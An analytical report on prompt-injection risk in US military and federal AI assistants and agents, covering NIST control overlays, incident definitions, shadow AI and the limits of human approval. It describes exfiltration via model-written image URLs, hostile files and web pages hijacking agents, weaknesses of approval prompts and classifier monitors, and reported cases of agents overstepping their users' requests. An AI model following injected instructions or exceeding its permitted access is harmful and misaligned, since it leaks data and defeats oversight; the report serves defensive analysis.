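The Army launched a replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, in May 2025. It runs on Ask Sage, a commercial platform that offers several companies' models. Ask Sage's founder, Nick Chaillan, told the magazine that the platform tags data and tracks who may see it, which would allow the permission checks that retrieval from a shared store needs. This is the seller's account, but an assessor can test such checks by ordinary methods.

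The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT at the end of December 2025, after more than 700,000 people had used it. Users got three weeks' notice and had no export tool, and the Air Force was still deciding what to do with their stored data. The Army kept CamoGPT as a research platform and uses it to test agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026).

### A hostile file in a closed chat system

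Suppose an officer uploaded a foreign report containing hidden instructions to one of the pilot systems in October 2024, and the model obeyed them. Assume also that the model had no tools, since the Marine Corps listed none.

The model could not send mail or change a record. Its context window held only what the officer had typed and uploaded, so the attacker could not reach anyone else's files. The model could still give the officer a false summary.

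The remaining path for leaking data was the displayed answer, as in EchoLeak. NIPRNet connects to the internet, so a browser there might have requested an image from an outside address that the model had written. Whether this would have worked depended on the chat page and the network's gateways. On SIPRNet, the request could not have reached the internet. An assessor can test for this path without a model by making the chat page display an answer that contains an outside image.

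The attacker also had to get his file to someone who would choose to upload it, and each upload gave him only one victim. This was good protection, and it existed mainly because the developers had left out some features. The table shows how features added later weakened it.

| Feature | Where and when | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Upload and retrieval of a user's own files | Both pilots, by October 2024 | One victim per upload |
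| Shared workspaces | NIPRGPT by July 2025, CamoGPT by late 2025 | One planted file could reach everyone in the workspace |
| Tools that users define | CamoGPT, by late 2025 | A hijacked model could act |
| Web search | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | He could publish a page instead of sending a file |
| Custom agents that teams share | GenAI.mil, March 2026 | One hijacked task could run through many steps |
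| Lasting projects | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, August 2026 | Hostile text could stay in use for months |

The CamoGPT entries for late 2025 come from a product page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The page also offers an API that lets users build their own client software. It describes CamoGPT as a prototype and limits the NIPRNet version to research, experiments and related support, so the Army added tools to a system it did not intend for routine work.

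### GenAI.mil and the web

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, offering Google's Gemini for Government to about three million military staff, civilians and contractors. Every tool on it is certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) said that Gemini used retrieval and checked its answers against Google Search to make them more reliable.

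Web search exposes the model to text that anyone can publish. It can also leak data, although a search query alone is a poor way to do so because it goes to the search company, where the attacker can't see it. The risk is much greater if the software also opens web addresses the model writes, since the attacker could own one of them. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for "scraping certain sources", which suggests that it reads web pages. Microsoft, by contrast, shipped Copilot to civilian agencies with web search turned off.

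OpenAI's version for the department, ChatGPT Mil, may have a safer design. *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece from Savage Minds, mentions an "Offline Search capability" that gives detailed citations. If this searches a stored copy of web pages, no query leaves the system while the user works, though the copy could still contain a hostile page.

### Agents that staff build

Google added Agent Designer to the platform on 10 March 2026. Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the software builds an agent for it (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can perform multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and be shared with teams.

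By mid-April staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). If security officers spent 30 minutes reviewing each agent, the reviews would take 51,500 hours, or about a year's work for 25 people.

Officials therefore can't realistically decide what each agent needs, as AC-6 would ideally require. They can instead set limits for the whole platform, such as which data sources any agent may open and which actions need approval. If ordinary code enforces these limits, they hold even for a badly designed agent. But the limits have to be loose enough for the most demanding legitimate agent, so most agents will have more access than they need.

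Sharing agents adds another problem, because a colleague who runs an agent may have access to files that its builder can't open. If the agent runs with the colleague's rights, the builder could write instructions that make it reach those files. The software should therefore treat a shared agent's instructions as text from the builder, not as a request from the colleague.

Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which a person is supposed to review. MeriTalk described two agents that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built with their users. One cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. The other cut a reporting process for the World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, which leaves an official little time to compare a report with the messages it is based on.

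### Three companies' models

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the department added ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Vincent reported that Anthropic's Claude was also due to join until the company and the Pentagon clashed over contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

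The same official told Nextgov that people could use whichever model they preferred for a task. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues described showed that models differ widely in how often they follow hostile text. The chance that a planted file works on GenAI.mil may therefore depend on which model the user picks, so an assessor would need separate results for all three.

ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose), and the Department of War plans to add features over time. Each new feature could change what a hijacked model can reach, so the official who accepted the risk in August should reassess it whenever the department adds one.

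### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks networks for the Army, is giving agents more dangerous work. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August, 17 teams with agents were scanning the department's network every day, and the task force had avoided the leading commercial models, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*.

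Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander of US Army Cyber Command, says the command treats each agent like a new human operator. "They're only allowed to do so much," he said in October, in remarks reproduced by The Vanguard USA. He said no agent had strayed yet, and he asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

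Starting an agent with few rights and adding them slowly fits AC-6 well, but the comparison with a new operator is a weaker guide to when to add them. A person who handles ordinary work carefully for months will probably stay careful, but the same record is poor evidence of how an agent will behave when an intruder writes text meant for it. A defensive agent reads such text as part of its job, because intruders leave file names, messages and log entries behind.

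The command should therefore loosen the limits based on how much harm each action could do. Cutting one computer off from the network is much easier to reverse than deleting its files.

Eubank said a human was in the loop for all work. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he described the agents checking in with the human team daily. A daily check lets the team correct an agent, but it comes too late to prevent an action the agent took earlier that day. Eubank also said an agent had done six months of an officer's work in two days. At that rate, a supervisor would have to check about three months of human work each day.

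Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported on documents showing that the military wants autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Working on enemy networks, these agents would read text that the adversary controls while carrying tools the Army would not want to lose.

### "If the adversaries attack our agents"

Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, told companies in August that vulnerable agents on the network would leave the Army worse off, because "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026). He wanted their help in adding agents without giving adversaries more to attack.

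He was speaking about Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that detect intrusions and respond to them. The Army's request to industry asked for these safeguards:

- a complete, automatic record of every action
- adjustable "confidence thresholds" that govern how strongly the system may respond
- a master kill switch that stops pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds
- an undo function for commands the agents trigger
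- zero trust, with existing security products acting as the enforcement points

The undo function is probably the most useful of these against prompt injection. If hostile text makes an agent block the wrong computers, staff can restore them, but they can't recall data that has already left. The thresholds help only if ordinary code or a separate detector supplies the confidence figure, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it report near certainty.

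More than 100 companies applied, and the Army planned to announce two awards on 16 October. The Army has not yet decided which responses agents may carry out on their own.

### Critics and official replies

*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion piece by Michael Aaron Cody in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that GenAI.mil gives adversaries more credentials, stored projects and software connections to attack. Cody expects people to grow careless with a tool they use every day, and he doubts that training will prevent it. He offers no evidence of a breach and doesn't discuss prompt injection. His argument is still relevant to it, because stored projects can hold hostile text, and careless users are more likely to upload it.

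A Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 14 October found that the division in charge of the Pentagon's responsible AI programme had filled three of its ten posts, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026). A council meant to share lessons between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a period that includes the Army's block of NIPRGPT. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganization.

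GAO was examining an ethics framework, so its findings are only indirect evidence about security. But the understaffed division belongs to the same office that chose Gemini for GenAI.mil (Google Cloud, 2025).

In response to such worries, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised the team that tests the safety and reliability of AI workflows. An unnamed official also told Breaking Defense that the Impact Level 5 authorization showed the agents met "rigorous security controls". Andrew Mapes, another senior official in Malpass's office, argued that the military had to move fast because its adversaries were doing so.

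Only the first reply addresses how the models behave. The Impact Level 5 authorization is good evidence about hosting and data handling. Speed may justify accepting a risk, but an official still needs an estimate of it.

### What is not public

None of these systems appears to have public test results for prompt injection. The Air Force said that a certified Defense Department red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) extensively tested NIPRGPT and its models, but it gave no figures. The Air Force treats the system's architecture, security mechanisms and incident response as controlled information. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing, also without public results.

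The department has good reason to keep its architecture private, since attackers could use the details. It has less reason to withhold an attack success rate reported with the model version, date and number of trials. CAISI has published such results for commercial models.

Public descriptions of GenAI.mil also leave open whose identity a custom agent uses, which data sources it can write to, and whether the chat page will load a URL that the model wrote. The department may well have tested all of this, but unless it shares the results internally, a unit choosing data sources for its agent has to guess what a hostile document could do with them.

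## How NIST's planned control overlays treat prompt injection

Since 2025, NIST has been developing overlays to SP 800-53, including one meant to identify the controls an agent needs. That overlay would leave a unit with less to guess when choosing data sources for its agent, but the only detailed text NIST has released is an outline for a different kind of AI. NIST won't require organizations to use the overlays, even when they are finished.

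### Five reports and a slipping timetable

NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 on control overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Each overlay was to address risks to a model's training, deployment and outputs, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

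For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) reorganized the plan into five reports and released an annotated outline of the second. The table gives the planned order of release.

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
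| NISTIR 8605D | Using agents, alone or in groups |

NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two reports to between April and June 2026 and put the final versions in 2027, "pending available resources". In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group doing this work, expected the predictive draft in summer and the agent draft in late summer or early fall, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). That schedule would have moved the agent report up from last place.

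On 2 December 2026 the project page listed no public draft of any of the five. NIST had last updated it on 20 October.

### From attacks to controls

The outline builds an overlay in three steps:

1. NIST takes the attacks and mitigations in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and matches them to SP 800-53 controls.
2. It identifies the controls that an organization should already have. NIST assumes a moderate-impact system with the whole moderate baseline in place.
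3. It tailors the controls to the use case, by changing a control's wording, filling in its blanks, or adding to the discussion that accompanies it.

Each control's entry then gives the stage of the model's life it applies to, any assumptions, and the taxonomy numbers of the matching attacks.

An overlay built this way depends on what the taxonomy contains. The 2025 edition, by Hamin and five co-authors, classifies attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to damage a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. A letter containing injected instructions could serve any of these goals by making the grants assistant refuse all further work, record a false "eligible", or email out a confidential file.

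For predictive AI, the taxonomy covers evasion (inputs made to fool the model), poisoning (corrupting its training data) and privacy attacks. It places direct and indirect prompt injection under generative AI, along with agent security. A predictive AI overlay therefore has little reason to cover prompt injection.

The taxonomy also pairs each class of attack with mitigations and discusses their limits. Matching a mitigation to a control is useful only if assessors can test the result, and they can't certify that a filter or a better-trained model stops injections.

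The draft successor that Hamin and four co-authors published in November should be a better basis for the agent report. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents and their mitigations, with a new index for citing those attacks precisely. Each entry in an agent overlay could cite that index. But NIST is still taking comments on the draft, and the project page names the 2025 edition as a source for the overlays. To use the new index in the agent report, NIST may have to wait for the final taxonomy or cite a draft.

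### Least privilege in the outline

The outline's entry for AC-6 tells organizations to authorize "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines" that the predictive system needs for its functions. It applies least privilege to people and to non-human identities such as AI agents. It also suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, and service accounts limited to particular datasets, model files and computers.

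This settles whether an agent's account falls under AC-6. The entry would do less to contain an injection, because its stated purpose is to ensure that only authorized people can use the model. In the grants office, an authorized officer is using the model when the hostile letter takes it over, and the damage depends on what the model can access.

NIST also expects permissions to change over the model's life, from training to deployment to maintenance. But an agent's needs can change from one request to the next, so an agency could review its permissions at every stage and still let it send email while it is only summarising.

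The entry changes AC-6's discussion but not its wording. In the outline, NIST adds discussion to all 11 sample controls, fills in a blank in one (how often to scan for vulnerabilities) and rewrites none. The determination statements that assessors use come from a control's wording and its blanks, so an overlay that changed only the discussion would improve the guidance on what to look for but add no new statements for them to judge as satisfied or not.

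### Why AC-4 is missing, and what that means for agents

AC-4 is not among the 11 samples or the 48 further controls that NIST proposed to include, although the 48 do include automatic voltage controls on power equipment.

NIST calls the list incomplete, and the moderate baseline it assumes already contains AC-4, so an organization that followed the outline would still have to enforce a flow policy. But the baseline alone can't explain why AC-4 is missing from the list, because it also contains AC-3 and AC-6, and NIST listed both. NIST included AC-6 to add AI-specific guidance. In January it had proposed no such guidance for AC-4, and the baseline doesn't include the AC-4 enhancements that use labels.

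The omission is defensible for predictive AI. In one of the outline's two scenarios, a model reads sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail and orders maintenance. In the other, a model scores job applicants from their résumés. An applicant can try to write a résumé that earns an undeserved score. But the model outputs only a prediction, so it can't disclose another applicant's details in a message, as an agent that reads the same résumé and can send mail could.

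The absence of AC-4 is therefore weak evidence that the agent report will omit it. NIST wrote the three-step method and the assumption about the baseline for the whole series, so both probably carry over, although NIST plans to revisit the assumption. The choice of controls probably won't, because NIST intends each overlay to have its own set. Organizations can also combine overlays, so an agency whose agent runs on a language model might need both 8605B and 8605D. NIST hasn't indicated which will deal with injection.

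Some of the outline's advice would be harmful if NIST copied it into the agent report. Under SI-3(8), which covers the detection of unauthorized commands, the outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Those commands have a fixed grammar, and programmers can keep them apart from the data, but hostile instructions in a letter are ordinary sentences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre rejected the comparison with SQL injection in the title of its post on prompt injection.

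The entry for SA-15(1), on quality metrics, has a similar problem. Under it, an organization may measure a model's resilience against known types of attack and is expected not to deploy a model that misses its target. MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, would have met a strict target and still failed against attacks designed specifically against it.

### What outsiders asked for

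In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a request for information on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). The request put three risks in one category: attacks through hostile data, such as indirect prompt injection; models with planted backdoors; and uncompromised models that cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back the adoption of agents. Most commenters thought that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organizations share information, and promote standards.

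The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside analysis of the filings, found that respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, most often wanted NIST to extend SP 800-53 and its other frameworks to agents rather than build a new regime. Companies that already meet those frameworks have an interest in keeping them. The institute also found that respondents ranked indirect injection as the leading threat and considered defences inside the model insufficient. If so, their views support applying an overlay's requirements to the software around the model.

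### When a hijacked agent counts as "instructed"

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on agents that depart from their operator's controls. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies think the practices may also suit organizations that deploy such agents.

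Several of the practices would also limit a hijacked agent. The agencies recommend least privilege, strict lists of network destinations, and routing any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is a good assumption about an attacker who controls an agent, too.

The definition of an "SI control incident" is narrower, covering significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. Under a footnote, the results of a prompt injection therefore count as instructed.

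In the earlier example, an assistant emails the file on application 117 to applicant 212. If the applicant's letter contained a hidden instruction to send the file, the email was instructed. If the assistant sent it for no reason anyone can find, the email was uninstructed and may be a control incident. The mail server's log is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs a record of everything in the context window to tell them apart.

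Suppose applicant 212 misunderstands the rules and writes, "please send me the other file as well", and the assistant sends it against the agency's policy. He is neither the operator nor an adversary. Read literally, the definition classes this email as uninstructed, although the model made the same mistake as with the hostile letter.

The opinion piece in TechRadar lists the exclusion of injections first among the guidance's blind spots. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote it takes the viewpoint of organizations that agents have harmed. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. In about half, the agent reached an outside organization that wasn't training or evaluating it. The objection also applies to agencies, because an officer whose file has gone to a stranger needs help before anyone knows why the assistant sent it.

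A second footnote explains the distinction. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. Data theft by prompt injection already fits the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers anything that jeopardizes the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. National Law Review summarizes the test for a control incident as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The response also differs. After an injection, the agency has to find the hostile document and everyone whose assistant read it, but that search does not help if the agent strayed on its own.

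NIST seems to be planning to divide its other guidance the same way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part of its revised incident-response guide for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Prompt injection would presumably belong in the first part. Until NIST writes that part, it has detailed practices for agents that go wrong on their own but only general ones for agents that someone hijacks. The distinction makes sense for explaining an incident afterwards, but it is a poor basis for deciding on the first day which procedures to start.

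### What an agent overlay would have to specify

NIST can do much more in an overlay than add discussion. It can even add new controls, and the January outline invited suggestions for them. Under SP 800-53, each agency makes most of the decisions that determine how far an injection can spread.

| Control | What each agency decides now | What an agent overlay could set |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 and AC-6(8) | Whether an agent's "assigned tasks" are its whole job or the current request | Rights for the current request, never exceeding those of the user |
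| AC-4 and AC-4(1) | The flow policy, and whether to use labels | Output inherits the labels of everything in the context window, and displaying an answer counts as sending it |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Whether to adopt the control | Tests in which a script plays a fully hijacked model and tries every way out |
| SI-10, checking input | Which inputs are invalid | A filter on outside text, with no claim that it stops injection |
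| AU-2, event logging | Which events to log | The source of every passage in the context window when the agent calls a tool |

The AC-4 row would make the greatest difference, because an assessor can only test the policy she is given. If NIST wrote the policy's minimum content into the overlay, including a rule that sending data to a forwarding service counts as sending it to the final destination, an assessor would have to fail a design like the one EchoLeak exploited. Label tracking blocks a lot of legitimate work, so NIST might have to accept alternatives, such as a reader model without tools or approval by a person who sees the exact action.

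In the outline, NIST focuses SC-7(10) on theft of the model and its training data, but for an agent, theft of the agency's own files is the more urgent concern. The outline does suggest testing whether an attacker can plant data that draws more information out, and a planted letter is a natural way to do that.

The requirements should apply to the software, as they do in NIST's tenets for agent identity, which Biometric Update summarised. NIST's claim that assessors can reuse their existing procedures would then hold for most of the overlay. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, describes agents as still hard to evaluate for vulnerabilities. An overlay could require a model's measured attack rate and the test conditions, but a low rate shouldn't be a reason to relax the other controls.

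Each requirement also needs a responsible party. The outline allows for a distinction between models that an organization hosts and those that a third party hosts. An agent overlay would also have to assign responsibility for source labels, which no FedRAMP rule gives to either the provider or the agency. Because overlays are voluntary, a provider might preserve those labels only if its customers or FedRAMP asked it to.

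The assumption about the moderate baseline could leave out some agents that need the overlay. NIST may select an enhancement without its base control because it assumes the organization already has that control. The low baseline includes neither AC-4 nor AC-6, so an agency with a low-impact assistant could adopt the whole agent overlay and have rules for labels but no general duty to enforce a flow policy.

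## What strict privilege costs, and how staff work around it

An agent overlay that limited an assistant's rights to the current request would also stop some legitimate work. FIDES, which also sets strict limits, completed only about half of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Other tasks would have to wait for approval, and someone would have to write the rules and keep them current. Some staff would take their work to tools that the agency doesn't control, which may leave the agency less secure than looser limits would.

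### What counts as shadow AI

*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) defines shadow AI as employees' use of AI tools without the knowledge or approval of their IT department. The term doesn't cover a grants officer who plans her holiday with ChatGPT on her own phone, because she isn't using it for agency work. It also doesn't cover her use of a public chatbot for work that involves only public information, if her agency permits that.

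Other cases are harder to classify as shadow AI. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads triggered security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA replied that he had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception granted to some employees and that it otherwise blocks the site, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) still treated the case as shadow AI, but whether it was depends on what the exception covered. In February 2026, Senator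 Grassley (2026) sent a letter asking for the exception's scope and a list of the uploaded documents.

An approved tool can also gain AI features after its approval. MeriTalk reported that a hospitality company allowed staff to use WhatsApp, and that after WhatsApp added Meta's AI, human resources employees uploaded sensitive records through it.

| Case | Did the employer approve the tool? | Did it approve this use? | Shadow AI? |
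|---|---|---|---|
| Officer plans a holiday on her own phone | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| CISA's acting director uploads contracting files | Yes, by exception | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hotel staff upload records through WhatsApp | The app, but not its AI feature | No | Yes |
| Clinicians at Veterans Affairs write patient notes with the department's chatbots | Yes | Not designed for it | No, but still a risk |

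An inspector general's report in June covered VA's two chatbots, which "are not designed specifically for clinical use", according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The department hadn't classed them as high-impact.

### The argument that strictness backfires

1. Strict limits make the approved assistant less useful.
2. Staff who find it less useful take their work to other tools.
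3. Those tools lie outside the agency's controls.
4. Strict limits can therefore lower security.

Limits make an assistant less useful only when a task runs into them. If officers use the grants assistant only to summarise letters, they lose nothing when it can no longer release payments. Requiring approval for every action is a greater burden. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, with an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use this mode ship about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Federal rules can also delay or prevent adoption. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO for its July 2025 report that complying with existing federal policy was a challenge in using generative AI.

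The clearest federal evidence that staff look elsewhere comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which blocked 39 AI websites on its network. Thomson Reuters reported that the agency's logs recorded 531 attempts to reach ChatGPT from 31 October 2023 to 29 January 2024. That is about six a day at an agency with tens of thousands of employees. Staff also reached one prohibited site nearly 200 times because nobody had written the rule to block it. The logs show demand for ChatGPT, but not the reason for it or what employees did on their own phones.

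Defense Department staff behaved similarly with messaging and video software. When the pandemic sent people home, some used unauthorized video conferencing applications and personal devices because parts of the department weren't ready for telework, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025). This supports the second premise, but those staff lacked a working tool. The federal cases involve blocked or missing tools, so they don't show that people abandon an approved assistant when its rights are narrowed.

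Industry surveys give a wider but weaker picture:

- Butler, who writes for Thomson Reuters' research arm, cites its 2026 survey, in which 27% of government professionals said they used unsanctioned AI tools, against 34% across all industries.
- KPMG in Canada (2025) found that 22% of Canadian public bodies had adopted AI, while half of the public servants who used it at work relied on public tools.
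- Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis*, a security vendor's blog post, relays a public-sector index. Where employers gave little support for AI, 64% of its enthusiastic users worked through personal logins and 70% used it without their manager knowing.
- Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* cites an EY survey in which 72% of federal respondents said their agency had made an AI tool available. Forrester adds that authorized tools don't eliminate shadow AI.

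The KPMG and Kiteworks figures fit the second premise. The Thomson Reuters figures fit it less well, because governments probably restrict AI more than private companies do, yet fewer of their staff reported unsanctioned use. Public servants may be less willing to admit to it, or their networks may block more.

The third premise is too strong. The network still records and blocks traffic on an agency's own computers, as the IRS logs and the CISA alerts show. But once the officer has retyped or photographed a document on a personal phone, the agency has no control over what happens next. The provider then holds federal data under consumer terms, and the agency may never learn of it.

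The harm from a prompt injection depends partly on what the hijacked model can reach. If the officer pastes an applicant's letter into a public chatbot and the letter hijacks the model, the model can reach what she pasted and whatever else her personal account holds or connects to, but not the agency's files. The agency has lost control of the letter, but the attacker gains less than from an approved assistant with access to every grants file. If she instead gives an outside agent her work password, an attacker who hijacks it can reach everything she can, and no agency software checks the agent's tool calls.

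### When strictness lowers security

The conclusion depends on how many tasks move. Let a be the expected harm from a task done with the approved assistant, u the expected harm from one done with an unapproved tool, and s the share of tasks that staff take outside. The average harm per task is

H = (1 − s)a + su

Suppose, using invented numbers, that loose limits give a = 3 and s = 5%, that strict limits cut a to 1, and that u is 20 in both cases. Under loose limits, H = 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.85. Under strict limits, H = 1 + 19s, which exceeds 3.85 only if s is above 15%. In this example, strict limits raise H only if they more than triple the share of tasks done outside.

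An agency would have to measure s to use this formula, and the surveys don't help much because they count people who have ever used an outside tool, not the share of tasks they take there. u also varies a great deal, from low for a published notice to high for an applicant's tax records. The argument is therefore sound as a warning, but it doesn't justify giving an assistant any particular access right.

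### Human approval

Agencies often try to keep an assistant both useful and under control by letting it propose actions for a person to approve. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted a person always involved, while Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could sustain this with cutbacks and limited contract support, MeriTalk reported. Phogat also wanted agencies to define their policies and workflows before going ahead with AI.

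Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than it seems. A person can be "in the loop" by approving every action, by approving only a few, or by reading the finished work. Rojas objected to having a person approve every action, and Phogat didn't specify which arrangement he meant, at least in MeriTalk's account.

The evidence on requiring approval for every action is discouraging. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone proves little because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a direct measure of approval fatigue. Anthropic's classifier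 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. People did better in an independent study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant as it attempted 18 actions over a day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. There was no attacker, and the prompts described each action in plain words.

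Yan also tested whether people could avoid the prompts by setting rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action.

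Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough, for example by showing a command without its effects. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

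Even a rested and careful approver can miss a prompt injection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For example, when the assistant tries to email file 117 to applicant 212, the approver can't tell that the idea came from the applicant's letter unless the software has kept a label showing the source.

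### What approvals cost in time

Suppose 1,000 employees use an assistant that makes 40 tool calls a day for each of them. One call in ten needs approval, and each approval takes 20 seconds:

1,000 × 40 × 10% = 4,000 approvals a day
4,000 × 20 seconds = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

Approvals take up the equivalent of nearly three full-time jobs, but that time is spread over 1,000 people who each spend only 80 seconds a day on four approvals. The total is sensitive to the assumptions.

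| Assumption changed | Approvals per day | Staff-hours per day | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 22 | 80 seconds |
| 8 seconds each, about the pace in Yan's study | 4,000 | 9 | 32 seconds |
| 2 minutes each, enough to open the file and check it | 4,000 | 133 | 8 minutes |
| Every call needs approval | 40,000 | 222 | 13 minutes |

The 8-second pace comes from Yan's participants, who took 142 seconds on average over 18 prompts. At that speed they let through about 40% of the overreach. Fast approval therefore gives weak results, and the slower version that would probably catch more takes six times as long as the 20-second estimate. None of these figures includes the time it takes to return to the interrupted work.

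Suppose also that one approval request in 1,000 is harmful, so the office receives four harmful requests a day. If staff catch 59.6% of them, as Yan's participants did, one or two get through each day. If they catch 13.6%, three or four do. Four prompts a day may cause less fatigue than 50 in one session, but Anthropic's test didn't cover that case.

### Comparing the remedies

An agency can have software refuse some actions outright, allow others, and send only the rest to a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this arrangement and sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If only a quarter of the 4,000 actions in the example are hard to undo, staff could spend a full minute on each of those 1,000 and still use about 17 hours a day, less than before. The sorting can miss risks, however, because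 an action that is easy to undo, such as booking a room, can still carry data out if it sends an invitation to an outside guest.

A model could do the sorting, as one does in Claude Code's auto mode. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the documents the agent has read, so instructions in a hostile letter can't reach it directly. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. Anthropic says it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

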